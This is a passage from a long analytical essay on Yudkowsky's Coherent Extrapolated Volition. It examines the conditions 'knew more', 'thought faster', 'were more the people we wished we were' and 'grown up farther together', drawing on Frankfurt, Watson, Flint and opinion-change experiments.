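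The genie example also supports less than Yudkowsky needs. It makes a good case that a powerful helper shouldn't carry out every order, but the helper could just refuse. A genie or a human friend can refuse to hand Fred a loaded gun, even if he has heard the argument against it and still disagrees, because they foresee that it will kill him. Doing something to Fred that he has rejected, on the grounds that a wiser Fred would be glad of it, needs a much stronger justification, which the example doesn't supply. The essay partly allows for this elsewhere, since CEV needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

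Yudkowsky later described one way in which an AI must take more care than a friend. In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, a reader said he would distrust an AI that persuaded him only by telling him new facts. Yudkowsky replied that there were some AIs he would trust to give him drugs and others he wouldn't trust to tell him the truth. He wrote that a human who tells you a true fact that changes your moral views is helping you. A superintelligence, however, could search through a huge number of sequences of arguments, and people may end up with different views depending on the order in which they hear things. He tentatively suggested that the AI consider all the sequences and look for what the results had in common.

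### Why care about an extrapolated volition?

Some readers asked Yudkowsky why they should care about their extrapolated volitions. He answered that any thought about what people should care about comes from a human brain. The dynamic extrapolates everything that produces such thoughts, including emotions, arguments and the ideas people pick up from each other, so it already includes whatever someone treasures, whether fairness, self-reliance or naughtiness. Yudkowsky added that a moral statement keeps its force even though physics can explain why someone made it.

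Yudkowsky gave a similar reply to people who think they have found the one true morality. If its logic would convince any human who listened with an open mind, then the extrapolated humans will accept it and the procedure will adopt it. He didn't expect this to happen, but he told anyone who believes that all goodness comes from the Pnakotic Manuscripts, an ancient text in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, "you're covered". He also considered the possibility that human judgment depends on hidden powers of carbon atoms that silicon can't match. In that case the AI would find that it couldn't predict people's moral judgments, and the project would fail early and harmlessly. It would fail in the same way if the AI predicted that people didn't want a machine without a soul to predict them.

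This is a good reply to the charge that CEV leaves morality out, but a weaker reason to accept CEV's results. A moral view that goes into the extrapolation may not survive it, so the ancient Greek who distrusted long reflection has grounds to call the method biased, and so do others. In the discussion of *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky considered religious fundamentalists whose values include never letting their values change. He thought that responding to factual arguments is always valid, but admitted "that itself is a moral judgment on my part". The dynamic would take such a believer's conviction into account, but would override it in the same step by adding knowledge.

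Yudkowsky gave a more modest reason for caring in the 2004 essay. He wrote that he didn't know all the arguments that could move him, and that there might be something in him that he would acknowledge if someone pointed it out. All he could do was take the reply he would give if he knew more, thought faster and met the other conditions, and "call it the right answer".

### Extrapolated volition as a theory of "right"

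In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky develops that remark into a theory of what "right" refers to. He identifies it with an enormous computation that covers whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives and much else, including the arguments that would sway the speaker. Nobody can write this computation out, but it is fixed, so if a pill made you want to kill people, killing would not become right. *Morality as Fixed Computation* compares this to a calculator that works out 2 + 3. If the calculator instead worked out what it would itself display when someone pressed those keys, any answer would be correct. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* states the theory more directly: for each person at each moment, what is right is the result of extrapolating that person's volition. People can be wrong about this result, as they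 can about the number of apples on a table, and a trustworthy AI could correct them. If it tells you that after enough thought you wouldn't want to eat cows, you have learned something about whether eating cows is right. But the theory doesn't imply that there are arguments that would move every possible mind, and an AI that wants only paperclips could know all this and go on making them.

A standard objection to definitions of this kind is the philosopher G. E. Moore's open-question argument. If "good" simply meant "what my extrapolated volition favors", it would be pointless to ask whether what my extrapolated volition favors is good, yet the question seems perfectly sensible. Yudkowsky replied in *The Meaning of Right* that both expressions refer to the same computation, and that anyone who could write both out in full would see that the question amounts to asking why A = A. Arbital's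 reply is that the two are the same, but that seeing this may take a lot of thought. Its page *Rescuing the utility function* compares this to heat, which turned out to be the disordered motion of particles, a fact nobody could have learned by thinking about how warmth feels. This explains how the question could seem open even if the theory is true, but it doesn't show that the theory is true. The same page concedes that its argument is in a sense circular, because it relies on the idea it is trying to repair when it says that people *should* keep the idea of "should" in this new form.

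### Why the result has no moral authority

If the theory is correct, people have good reason to listen to a reliable forecast of their own extrapolated volition. In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, the philosopher Toby Ord asked about an imaginary woman, Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky replied that "should", as people ordinarily use it, refers to her extrapolated values, so Mary should presumably pursue everyone's pleasure even before she hears the arguments. In 2004 he had similarly called it silly and harmful to argue with your own extrapolated volition, because you would be inventing reasons to reject a good answer you would otherwise have reached.

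CEV extrapolates humankind rather than Mary or Fred, so Yudkowsky could deny that it had any moral authority over someone who disagreed with it. He wrote that if it did something he disagreed with, there might be reasons he hadn't realized, or he might be an ornery person who would find fault with anything. But his own extrapolated volition might also disagree with humanity's, the extrapolation might be wrong, or a different starting program might have produced a different result. He couldn't tell from the disagreement alone which explanation was correct, and several of them give him no reason to defer.

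Yudkowsky also guessed that CEV would settle for a solution that was good enough across the range of people's possible wishes, rather than the best one. That solution might not match any individual's best decision, or even how a real, grown-up humankind would vote. When a correspondent asked whether he was building CEV because his moral philosophy told him to want what everyone else wants, he said no. His own moral philosophy might or might not pay attention to humanity's extrapolated volition, and implementing CEV was just his attempt not to be a jerk. In *The Meaning of Right* he took the same attitude toward any outside authority. Even if a great light in the sky announced that pain was better than happiness, people would still have to decide for themselves whether to follow it.

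## Adding knowledge and thinking time

Yudkowsky's AI would work out Fred's volition by predicting how a model of Fred's mind would respond to upgrades such as new knowledge, a year of thought or another fifty years of growing up. "Knew more" and "thought faster", the first two conditions in the definition of CEV, are the simplest of these upgrades.

### New facts and better reasoning

Fred asks for the wrong box because he is missing a fact. In Yudkowsky's example for "thought faster", someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week to think, they would see and prefer a simple way that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. They already know about the ropes and the bear, but haven't worked out how to use them.

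A perfect reasoner would need only more knowledge, because it would see at once everything that follows from what it knows, but people also need more time to think. If K is Fred's beliefs and T is his way of thinking, then his wish after n hours of thought is T(K, n). "Knew more" replaces K with a larger and more accurate set of beliefs, while "thought faster" increases n. In a real brain these changes overlap, since a year of thought also changes what someone believes. But K and T can go wrong separately. A falsehood in K will mislead Fred however long he thinks, and a bad habit in T may do more damage the longer he thinks.

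Extra thinking can change the answer, but speed alone doesn't. A mind running a thousand times faster gets through a year of thinking in under nine hours and reaches the same conclusion. By "faster," Yudkowsky also meant thinking better, including through straightforward changes that let Fred's existing thought processes use more computing power or more neurons.

Fred could actually spend another week thinking about the banana, and he would recognize the result as his own idea. But nobody has ever had twice as many neurons, and there are many ways to wire in the extra ones, each of which might produce a different smarter Fred. Yudkowsky didn't say how to tell which ways are straightforward. He did accept that the less Fred understands of what his smarter self wants, the greater the distance, and that a more distant wish gives the AI weaker grounds for acting. So making Fred smarter may improve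 his answers but also weaken the AI's grounds for acting on them.

### Why Yudkowsky called it a question of fact

The AI approximates an *idealized* version of these upgrades. A real year alone in a room would make Fred lonely and bored. Another fifty years would give him experience but might also damage his memory. The idealized version presumably keeps the experience and leaves out the damage, so someone has to decide which changes count as damage.

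Yudkowsky wanted the programmers to set up the question so that approximating the answer would be "a question of simple fact". Once they have fixed the upgrades, predicting what Fred would conclude requires evidence about him and sound reasoning, not moral wisdom. The prediction can be approximate. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI is 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing with some proposition. He thought quantum randomness might mean that there is no definite answer, even in principle, about what one person would conclude, but there could still be a fact about the range of possible answers. Many details of individual minds might only widen that range, in which case the AI could leave them out. That would also help it avoid simulating anyone in so much detail that the simulation becomes a person.

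Yudkowsky wrote "knew more" and not "were wiser" because the AI needs a factual question to answer. He pointed out that you can't ask how you would define the made-up word "flongy" if you were flongier. Similarly, an AI can't make Fred wiser until it has some idea of what wisdom is. But it can predict how Fred would define wisdom if he knew more and had thought longer. It can then make its model of Fred wiser by that definition, ask the model for a better definition, and repeat, keeping track of how far the model has moved from the real Fred.

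That only works if "knew more" doesn't contain a hidden judgment about wisdom. In his later restatement on Arbital, Yudkowsky acknowledged that even a term like "know more" seems complicated and value-laden.

### Which facts, and how Fred learns them

One such judgment is which facts to add. Someone who tells Fred only true things can still influence what he wants by choosing which ones to tell him. *Information, partisanship, and preferences in a pandemic* describes a December 2020 experiment that randomly assigned 5,009 American adults to read different short texts about COVID-19. The comparison group read, accurately, that daily cases had recently reached a record. Reading a different text changed people's policy preferences by 4.7 percentage points on average, though only 36% of these comparisons were statistically significant. People who read that the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended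 in-person schooling were 15 points more likely to support it than the comparison group.

The 2016 wording on Arbital avoids this kind of selection because people would know "everything the AI knew". They would know the record, the recommendation and the evidence behind the recommendation, so they wouldn't have to take the pediatricians' word for it.

But no human brain could hold everything a superintelligence knows. The AI would have to enlarge Fred's mind, so it could no longer give him more knowledge without also making him smarter. Its knowledge would also include forecasts of its own actions, which depend on what Fred would want. Yudkowsky had noticed a similar circularity in 2004. CEV predicts what people will later value, but CEV is itself one of the main forces shaping that future. He was still looking for an order of steps that would avoid an infinite recursion.

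The later wording also has people "consider all the arguments". The number of possible arguments is unlimited, and most of them are bad. Yudkowsky had already noted that people's views may depend on the order in which they consider arguments. An ideal reasoner's views wouldn't, since learning A and then B leads to the same probabilities as learning B and then A. Ten arguments can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and twenty in about 2.4 quintillion. Yudkowsky tentatively suggested looking for what all the sequences have in common, but with so many sequences this would require a shortcut, such as examining only a sample of them.

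Arbital suggests a more modest remedy for the person with circular pizza preferences. If their answer varies wildly with how someone explains the circularity, the helper can fall back on simpler help, such as letting them pick their own toppings. That seems sensible for pizza, but a superintelligence will face questions with no such harmless fallback.

Fred could also learn about an outcome by living through it. On Arbital, "increased knowledge" means knowing more facts and what to expect from one's choices. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge set a higher standard, which Scott Althaus quotes in his book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*. She defined people's interests as what they would prefer with perfect information, including what they would learn if they could "live out the consequences of each choice" before deciding.

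It is hard to give one person first-hand knowledge of different lives. Suppose Fred is choosing between life as a monk and life as a sailor. If the AI's model of Fred spends forty years in a monastery and then goes to sea, it judges sailing as a former monk would. The AI could run two copies of the model, one living each life, but neither copy would know both. It could merge their memories, but no human has ever had a mind like that, and it's unclear whether the merged mind's preferences would still be Fred's.

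The AI also has to determine when to stop adding knowledge and thinking time. An extra week is enough for the banana because anyone can see that the new plan is better. There is no such check for moral questions, and a greatly improved Fred might not be a good judge of the present Fred's interests. A commenter on the Arbital page mentions philosopher David Sobel's objection, in which a perfected adviser recommends death for the original person, whose life now looks hopelessly inferior. The commenter suggests giving the improved self only knowledge and skills that the person could have gained with enough time and resources. That self would see the original as misinformed rather than hopeless. The result then depends on how much time counts as enough, and a limit of one human lifetime would exclude most of what the AI knows.

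### Valid arguments and hacked brains

In Arbital's example of a mind changed by argument, someone wants revenge on the Capulet family but gives it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. The page on extrapolated volition as a moral theory raises the possibility that a mind could also be changed by rotating spirals of pixels that effectively hack a human brain. If the AI counted everything that could change a person's mind, it would have to count the spirals. The page therefore distinguishes valid arguments from "arguments that merely change our minds", and draws the line by standards that people themselves would endorse.

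It matters when the AI asks for that endorsement. If it asks afterward, a spiral that made Fred forgive the Capulets could also have made him approve of spirals. If it asks beforehand, Fred may turn down a good argument because he doesn't yet understand it. To avoid this, the AI could ask him beforehand about methods instead of particular arguments. He can probably say that he wants evidence, but not flashing lights, to change his mind, without knowing where either would lead. He may be less sure about a photograph of a starving child. It might make him take seriously something he already knew, or distract him from a larger problem that nobody has photographed.

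Factual questions could help test the methods. If some style of persuasion leads Fred to the empty box as often as to the diamond, the AI can stop using it. This would probably rule out the spirals, but not a trick that works only on moral questions, where the answer can't be checked in the same way.

In one of Yudkowsky's cases, Fred refuses to consider that the diamond could be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet he would be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky classified Fred's volition in this case as muddled. It can therefore still be extrapolated despite Fred's stubbornness, but the result is weaker.

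### What kind of thing can become wiser?

All this assumes that a model of Fred contains whatever allows a person to grow wiser. In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Alex Flint questioned that assumption with four thought experiments. Flint agreed that a powerful AI should be guided by the wisdom people would gain as they matured, but thought Yudkowsky had left out a theory of what in a person can mature.

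One example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a clear goal, a map and a planning program, which should make it easy to extrapolate. Given a floor plan of the entire Earth and a better planner, it will try to vacuum the entire Earth. Learning more will never lead it to evaluate whether vacuuming is worthwhile.

CEV has a partial answer, because it extrapolates humans, who revise their goals. Yudkowsky described his own attempts to find out what he should care about as "chipping away at the question", and said he intended CEV to extrapolate this process. But he didn't identify the part of the mind responsible for it, so a programmer couldn't check that a simplified model had kept that part.

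Flint also imagined an AI that extrapolates a person and then acts on what the wiser person would *dream* about. This seems like a bad idea, but dreams and desires both happen in minds, and Flint wanted a principle that explains why an AI should follow desires and not dreams. Yudkowsky would probably answer that CEV extrapolates how people make decisions, including their ability to look at an imagined outcome and think "Yuck". People need that ability to judge the outcomes their dreams produce. One could add that people wouldn't want their dreams to run the world, but that reply assumes that what people want is the right thing to ask about.

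In another of Flint's cases, someone builds a model of a person from their tweets by counting how often each word follows another. No method of extrapolation could get wisdom out of that table. A large language model trained on everything Elon Musk has tweeted would contain more, but Flint saw no way to tell whether it contained enough. Yudkowsky's measure of spread should help, since an AI with too little information about someone ought to be very uncertain about them, but it won't if the AI is confident in a bad model. Programmers could test a model by having it predict how real people changed their minds over ten years, but a model that passed might still be unable to predict a change far larger than anyone has undergone.

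The last case is set in a world where everyone believes in astrology. Researchers there build a simulated environment for people to grow wiser in, and adjust it until the planets govern human affairs, as the researchers are sure they do in reality. The simulated people study their world carefully and become convinced astrologers. CEV can handle this version if the added knowledge comes from the AI's own investigation and not from its programmers' beliefs. Flint also worries about deeper assumptions, such as that the world has a state that changes according to laws. If the AI can't represent the alternative to a mistaken assumption, more evidence won't correct the mistake.

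Arbital suggests handling such gaps by first building an AI that understands what people mean by their instructions, and then telling it to carry out CEV. Flint replied that if people don't know how to extrapolate wisdom, the AI will find no clear thought behind the instruction. That seems too strong. Flint's examples work because readers can see that the vacuum cleaner, the dreams and the table of words won't do, and an AI could learn from such judgments. But people have no such ready judgment about the model of Musk, and an AI would need guidance most in cases like that.

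### Does knowledge bring people closer?

Yudkowsky expected people to agree more if they knew more and had more time to think. People may disagree because they have guessed differently about a simple fact, which more knowledge should correct, or because some of them have found a poor solution to a problem, which more thought should improve.

However, people can agree because one of them is mistaken. Suppose Ann supports a new dam because she thinks it will lower her electricity bill, and Ben supports it because he thinks it will protect the fish. They then learn that the dam will protect the fish but raise electricity bills. Ben still supports it, but Ann no longer does. The overall effect of knowledge on agreement therefore depends on how often mistakes cause disagreement and how often they cause agreement.

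Political scientists have studied a mild form of "knew more". Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, used policy questions from the American National Election Studies of 1988 and 1992 to simulate a fully informed public. The method estimates how political knowledge relates to opinion among people with similar backgrounds, then predicts what everyone would say if they were as well informed as the most knowledgeable. The actual public was more progressive than the simulated one on some issues and more conservative on others. The simulation can't show that knowledge caused the difference, because well-informed people may also differ from less informed people in other ways.

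Public opinion can also shift without people agreeing more. If a share p of the public supports a policy, the chance that two random people disagree about it is 2p(1 − p). A rise in support from 40% to 60% reverses the majority but leaves that chance at 48%. A rise from 60% to 80% lowers it to 32%, and a fall from 80% to 60% raises it back to 48%.

Experiments give better evidence about cause. According to *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026), much of the classic research cast doubt on whether facts could change political attitudes, but recent work finds that people usually move toward the evidence. The shift tends to be small. Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues combined the results of randomized experiments on public support for government policies. In 35 comparisons covering 30,858 people, evidence that a policy worked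 raised support by 0.11 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.15). That would move someone from the 50th percentile of support to about the 54th.

Researchers have also tested whether facts bring opponents together. The best-informed partisans are often the most polarized, but Stagnaro and Amsalem point out in *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization* that this correlation doesn't show that knowledge divides people. In their experiment, they rewarded people for learning a variety of facts about gun control. Aharon (2025) reports in *Bridging Political Debates* that participants who engaged with balanced facts moved toward more moderate views, and that the effect was still there a month later.

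Other experiments are less encouraging. In a study of the 2022 Brazilian elections, *Dynamics of sociopolitical polarization and effects of misperception-correcting information*, researchers corrected people's beliefs about what others thought. The gap between supporters of Bolsonaro and Lula narrowed by only 0.04 to 0.05 in standardized terms on abortion and the Amazon, and it didn't narrow consistently on racial and social quotas. *Can Evidence-Based Information Shift Preferences Towards Trade Policy?* covers American survey experiments from 2018 to 2022 in which some participants read about the jobs and lower prices that trade brings. Reading this made them, especially Republicans, choose more protectionist policies, and it widened the gap between the parties.

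The trade result is evidence that adding facts doesn't always bring people closer, but it doesn't show that they would still disagree if they knew everything. The researchers' explanation is that people interpret new information through their existing beliefs. Someone who knew all about trade would have fewer mistaken ones. People's values might still differ, though. Two people could agree exactly on what a tariff would do and still disagree about whether cheaper goods for millions are worth the loss of a town's only factory.

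We also can't predict the outcome of CEV by scaling up the results of these experiments. Ten times as many facts won't necessarily have ten times the effect, since later facts may repeat earlier ones or reverse their influence. Participants received a limited amount of information, mostly about policies, and people can disagree about a policy while wanting the same result from it, such as fewer shootings. CEV would also have to predict what people would want as ends in themselves. The experiments test only the "knew more" part of CEV, and none of them tested what people would want after an extra year of thinking or with a larger brain.

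## Extrapolating people toward who they wish to be

The third condition in the definition of CEV, "were more the people we wished we were", deals with motives that people are ashamed of. Knowledge and time to think won't necessarily remove these motives. A man who learns everything about his enemy and thinks about him for another year may end up hating him more. Yudkowsky wrote that everyone has parts of themselves they would change if they could, and he wanted the AI to take account of those wishes when predicting what people would want.

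### Fred and Steve

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to murder a man named Steve. In the simpler version, Fred has deeply repressed this desire and consciously believes that murder is wrong. Killing Steve on his behalf would obviously not be helping Fred. (Yudkowsky adds that he would refuse to kill Steve in any case, and is asking only whether it would count as help.)

In the harder version, Fred has decided to kill Steve. The AI works out his volition as follows:

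1. It notes the reason Fred gives, which is that Steve hurts people and someone needs to stop him.
2. It looks at Fred's other beliefs and hopes. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody.
3. It predicts how that hope will develop. Fred will learn that celestial beings are a myth, but his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger over the years anyway.
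4. It traces the history of his decision and finds that he wants to kill Steve because he hates him. The reason he gave is a rationalization.
5. It predicts what Fred would want if he felt less hatred. He would reject the killing and be horrified that he had ever planned it.

Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

The fifth step wouldn't show much by itself, because weakening almost any emotion changes what a person wants. If the AI weakened Fred's love for his daughter, he might regret paying for her wedding, but that wouldn't mean he was wrong to pay. Weakening his hatred is justified because Fred himself hopes to lose it. His real motive matters too, because Steve might be dangerous. If Fred were trying to protect people, he might still want Steve stopped after losing his hatred, though perhaps not killed.

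Yudkowsky called this a medium-distance volition, meaning that Fred would accept it only after a lot of education and argument, but would then find it obvious. Telling him which box holds the diamond takes one sentence, but to accept the AI's conclusion about Steve, he would have to admit that his stated reason is an excuse and then imagine himself without a feeling he has now. Yudkowsky suspected that if people routinely modified their own minds, they would consider this distance short, and Fred's regret about Steve would seem as ordinary as regret over picking the wrong box.

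### Wants about wants

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a well-known account of wishes like Fred's in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He called a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or not have some desire a second-order desire. He compared two drug addicts who both always give in. One hates his addiction and wants his desire to abstain to win. The other, whom Frankfurt called a "wanton", may also feel torn and may plan cleverly to get the drug, but doesn't care which desire wins. Frankfurt argued that the unwilling addict makes the desire to abstain more truly his own, and can therefore say that the craving moves him against his will.

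Fred resembles the unwilling addict, except that he hasn't noticed which desire is moving him. Frankfurt's account allows for this, since he thought people could be unaware of some of their desires or deceive themselves about them.

Yudkowsky calls Fred's hatred merely human and his wish to outgrow it "humane", because the wish concerns the person Fred wishes he were. Such wishes can make a person easier or harder to predict. Someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. But someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to be may be unpredictable on hundreds of other questions.

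It isn't obvious why a want about a want should override an ordinary one. Watson (1975) objected in *Free Agency* that second-order wants are themselves just desires, so they add more competing desires to a conflict without giving any of them special status. Fred might be ashamed of his wish to be gentle, and then he would need a third-order want to settle the matter, and so on. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one desire. Watson called that arbitrary, and Frankfurt later conceded that his account of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", according to Peeters in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. *It's Easy Being Free* adds that people can resolve such a conflict by revising the second-order want instead, and that this may be more rational.

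Regret doesn't settle whether to favor Fred's gentle hopes or his hatred either, since a Fred with twice the hatred might look back on those hopes with contempt. In Yudkowsky's example, the reason to favor the hopes is the prediction that they would survive the loss of the myth and grow stronger with age, whereas Fred's excuse for killing Steve would not survive an honest look at his motives. If his hatred also grew stronger as he learned and aged, the example would be much less clear.

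Watson thought the important distinction was between desiring something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, but he sees nothing good about doing it. Watson defined a person's values as the principles and goals they would say, in a calm and honest moment, make up a good and defensible life. Fred's belief that hatred never justifies killing seems to be one of his values. An AI could therefore reject the murder without predicting decades of personal growth. But CEV also has to handle cases in which people's present values are mistaken, so it can't rely on those values alone.

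### Deciding which desires count

The phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that the AI also considers which of their desires people want it to use. Before the AI uses Fred's volition to determine what a Friendly AI should be, it asks whether Fred wants a given desire included in that volition.

A person can want to have a desire without wanting to satisfy it. Frankfurt imagined a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. He doesn't want to take the drug, and he may even make sure he can't. If an AI extrapolated him toward the person he wishes to be, it would give its model of him the craving. If it then counted the craving among his wishes, it would wrongly conclude that he wanted the drug.

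The result can also depend on when the AI asks people who they wish to be. Suppose a devout woman thinks her curiosity about other religions is sinful and wants the AI to leave it out. If the AI asks her before extrapolating her any further, it will remove her curiosity, and the extrapolated version of her may think for another fifty years without examining her belief that it was sinful. If the AI first gives her more knowledge and time to think, she may decide that her curiosity is harmless and keep it.

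Yudkowsky put the question about desires early in the order of evaluation. He would accept a starting program that tried a second order if the first produced no agreement among people. If the second also failed, the program should stop, because humankind apparently doesn't want anything in the relevant sense. He did not want it to try every order. A program can apply four improvements to a person in 24 orders, and if it tried them all, it might find agreement by luck. Even real agreement wouldn't show which order was fair to the devout woman.

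### Growing wiser in rounds

The AI asks a better-informed Fred to define wisdom, then repeatedly improves his definition until it stops changing, because it can't get the definition by asking a Fred who is already wise.

For example, suppose Fred now believes that a wise man never changes his mind.

- **Round one.** The AI adds knowledge, including the histories of chiefs who ignored bad news and led their people to disaster. The better-informed Fred says that a wise man changes his mind when the evidence changes. The AI alters its model to fit this definition.
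- **Round two.** The altered Fred reviews his own past quarrels and notices that he only ever looked for bad news about people he disliked. He now says that a wise man also distrusts whatever he concluded while he was angry. The AI alters the model again.

If the model gives the same definition when the AI asks a third time, the process has reached a steady state.

The same steps in a different order give a different answer. Suppose the AI first makes Fred wise by his present definition, so that he never changes his mind, and only then shows him the histories. He dismisses them and still says that a wise man never changes his mind. This is also a steady state, and the AI reaches it sooner. A stable answer therefore shows only that Fred agrees with himself. Yudkowsky avoids this problem by adding knowledge first, but a definition adopted in a later round could also prevent all further correction.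 Some people might never reach a steady state. A cautious Fred might admire boldness, then come to admire caution once the AI had made him bold.

### What people say they want to become

Fred wants to be kinder, and Yudkowsky guessed that most people have a similar wish. Emily Reynolds (2020), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes a 2016 study in which 78% of people wanted more of at least one of the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion or emotional stability.

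Morality seems to be a lower priority. Sun and Goodwin (2020), in *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, asked 800 people how much they wanted to change each of their traits, and 958 people who knew them well how much change they wanted to see in them. Both groups wanted less change in moral traits such as honesty, compassion and fairness than in anxiety, sociability or productiveness, even after the researchers controlled for people's current levels of each trait. A series of British studies, *What's In It for Me?*, found two likely reasons. People saw fewer moral faults than other faults in themselves, and they expected moral improvement to do less for their well-being. *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* similarly found that a trait's relationship with well-being predicted the wish to change it better than its moral importance did.

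If the AI took these wishes at face value, it would mostly make people calmer, more sociable and more productive. If Fred still hated Steve, being calmer and more productive would probably make him better at killing Steve.

Other studies are more encouraging. In *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral*, 1,818 participants each described one change that would make them more moral, most often becoming more compassionate. In *Moral Migration*, which followed people for 15 weeks, most wanted more empathy, and those who did tended to gain it faster than those who didn't. So many people do want to be kinder, even if they want other changes more.

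Here too, the order of the steps could affect the result. If people overlook their moral faults, better self-knowledge might strengthen their wish to change, so the AI should give them that knowledge before asking who they wish to be. But that won't help with people who see their faults clearly and correctly expect that fixing them wouldn't make them happier.

### When the ideal is a bad one

Frankfurt didn't think second-order wants had to be moral. He called them evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and he mentioned people who are moved by kindness when they intend to be nasty. A young gang member, for example, might be ashamed of pitying his victims. Applied literally, Yudkowsky's condition would have the AI extrapolate him toward feeling less pity.

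Yudkowsky considered an AI that extrapolates people's compassion but not their hatred. He objected that a programmer who chooses compassion relies on a human judgment that compassion is better, and argued that the AI should extrapolate this ability to judge instead. That works for Fred, who already disapproves of hatred, but not for the gang member. The AI might find that he admires hardness only because the gang frightens him, and would stop if he felt safe. If he would go on admiring it whatever he learned, his volition is cruel, and CEV relies on other people's opposition to keep the AI from acting on it.

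*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) criticizes CEV for being "volitional all the way down", since its only standard is what people would want. It proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that no extrapolated wish could override. For example, if idealized humanity approved of some benevolent deception, a CEV would carry it out, but this floor would prevent that. But an AI could help the gang member accurately, honestly and competently, so the floor would stop it only where the law did. Ruling out cruelty itself would require another moral rule, and Yudkowsky refused to write moral rules into the starting program.

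Wishing to be more obedient creates a different problem. In a footnote, Frankfurt describes someone who admires another person so much that he wants to be moved by the same desires, without knowing what they are. Suppose a preacher has 10,000 followers like this. If the AI extrapolates them toward their ideal, the preacher's wishes count 10,001 times, even though everyone has equal weight. Some followers would lose interest if they knew what the preacher really wanted. Others may value obedience for its own sake and would defer to the preacher if the AI asked them what wisdom is.

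People may also hold an ideal only for show, or out of habit. Watson describes someone whose upbringing makes them recoil from divorce although they see no reason to stay married. They may call divorce wicked and feel guilty about it, but Watson denies that this makes opposition to divorce one of their values. To test whether Fred is sincere about outgrowing hatred, the AI could predict whether he would let someone remove his hatred if nobody would ever find out. If he would refuse, his ideal may be for show, or he may be afraid of letting anyone alter his mind, and the AI would have to tell which.

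### Self-knowledge in place of aspiration

The 2016 version on Arbital drops the phrase about the people we wished we were. In its extrapolation, people instead know themselves perfectly and have better self-control or a better ability to modify themselves. In Arbital's example, someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes they are doing it out of goodness. A printout of their emotions would show a lot of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and seeing it would change their mind.

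Self-knowledge would similarly show Fred that he hates Steve, but it might not change his decision. The campaigner presumably already disapproves of acting out of bitterness, but Fred could read his own printout and decide that Steve deserves to be hated. Better self-control might keep him from killing Steve, but the AI still wouldn't know what he would want without the hatred. The ability to modify himself comes closer, since he could use it to remove the hatred. But Arbital's separate page on extrapolating an individual mentions only self-knowledge and some self-control. The 2016 wording therefore loses the explicit instruction to follow people's hopes about their own character, including how those hopes would develop over the years.

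The change also has advantages. Fred's motives are more a matter of fact than what would make him a better person. And the AI no longer extrapolates the gang member toward cruelty just because he admires it, though he might still choose cruelty if he could modify himself.

Self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others, and Arbital leaves this open. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a similar problem for AI alignment in general, since people have preferences at several levels and it is unclear which level should have authority. Always putting conscience above appetite would be wrong for some people. Watson describes a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil, and for him self-control would presumably mean suppressing them. But Watson also describes people with a puritan upbringing who have come to think that sexual pleasure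 is worthwhile, and for them self-control would mean overcoming the inhibitions they still have. The AI would have to work out what each person really values, which is much of the difficulty with the 2004 wording.

### Why the AI extrapolates everyone

Many of these problems would be smaller if the AI extrapolated only people who were already wise and kind. Yudkowsky didn't want the programmers to choose these people, or the AI to look for people who judge themselves wiser and kinder than others. Most people seem confident of their own virtue. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* describes a survey of 187,957 people in 11 European countries, who thought that words like "honest" and "faithful" described them better than "clever" or "wise" did.

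Extrapolated humankind might itself decide to give wise and kind people more weight. Yudkowsky strongly disliked this idea, which he said "smacks of disenfranchisement", but he didn't rule it out. A majority would still have to decide what "wisdom" and "kindness" meant, so the AI would have to extrapolate everyone first.

Extrapolating people toward who they wish to be also gives the AI less reason to select particular people to consult. If a bad-tempered man wishes he were patient, the AI consults a patient version of him. The AI would probably have to extrapolate wise people too, but they would still have one advantage, because it would need to change them less and could be surer of the result.

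The method has little to extrapolate from in infants. Frankfurt counted all very young children as wantons, because they have no wishes about which of their desires should move them. Yudkowsky noted that an infant's genes and parents supply the idea that it should become an adult human, and that this idea isn't in the infant's own mind at six months. If the AI extrapolated infants from their own minds alone, it might turn them into some kind of super-infant. Yudkowsky thought that would be "following philosophy off a cliff", and he wanted a procedure in which other people's wishes could prevent it.

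## Extrapolating people together

The fourth condition in the definition of CEV, "had grown up farther together", includes people's influence on one another in the extrapolation. Infants need other people to become adults, and adults go on changing one another. Yudkowsky gave two reasons for not extrapolating each person in isolation. First, people predictably live among others, so a model without company would be inaccurate. Second, some of the forces that make people nicer are social, so the AI would miss them.

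Suppose Fred hates Steve. Over the next ten years, Steve's daughter might tell Fred that her father is ill. A friend Fred admires might stop laughing at his jokes about Steve. A court might settle the land dispute that started the quarrel, and a popular song might make forgiveness seem braver than revenge. To predict whether Fred will still hate Steve, the AI has to model conversations, who influences whom, which institutions people share and how ideas spread. It has to model these together, because the song reaches Fred only if people he knows sing it.

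In the same ten years, Fred's friends might also goad him into killing Steve. Yudkowsky mentioned the social forces that contribute to niceness, but he gave no evidence that being around others makes people nicer on balance.

### Which social forces to leave out

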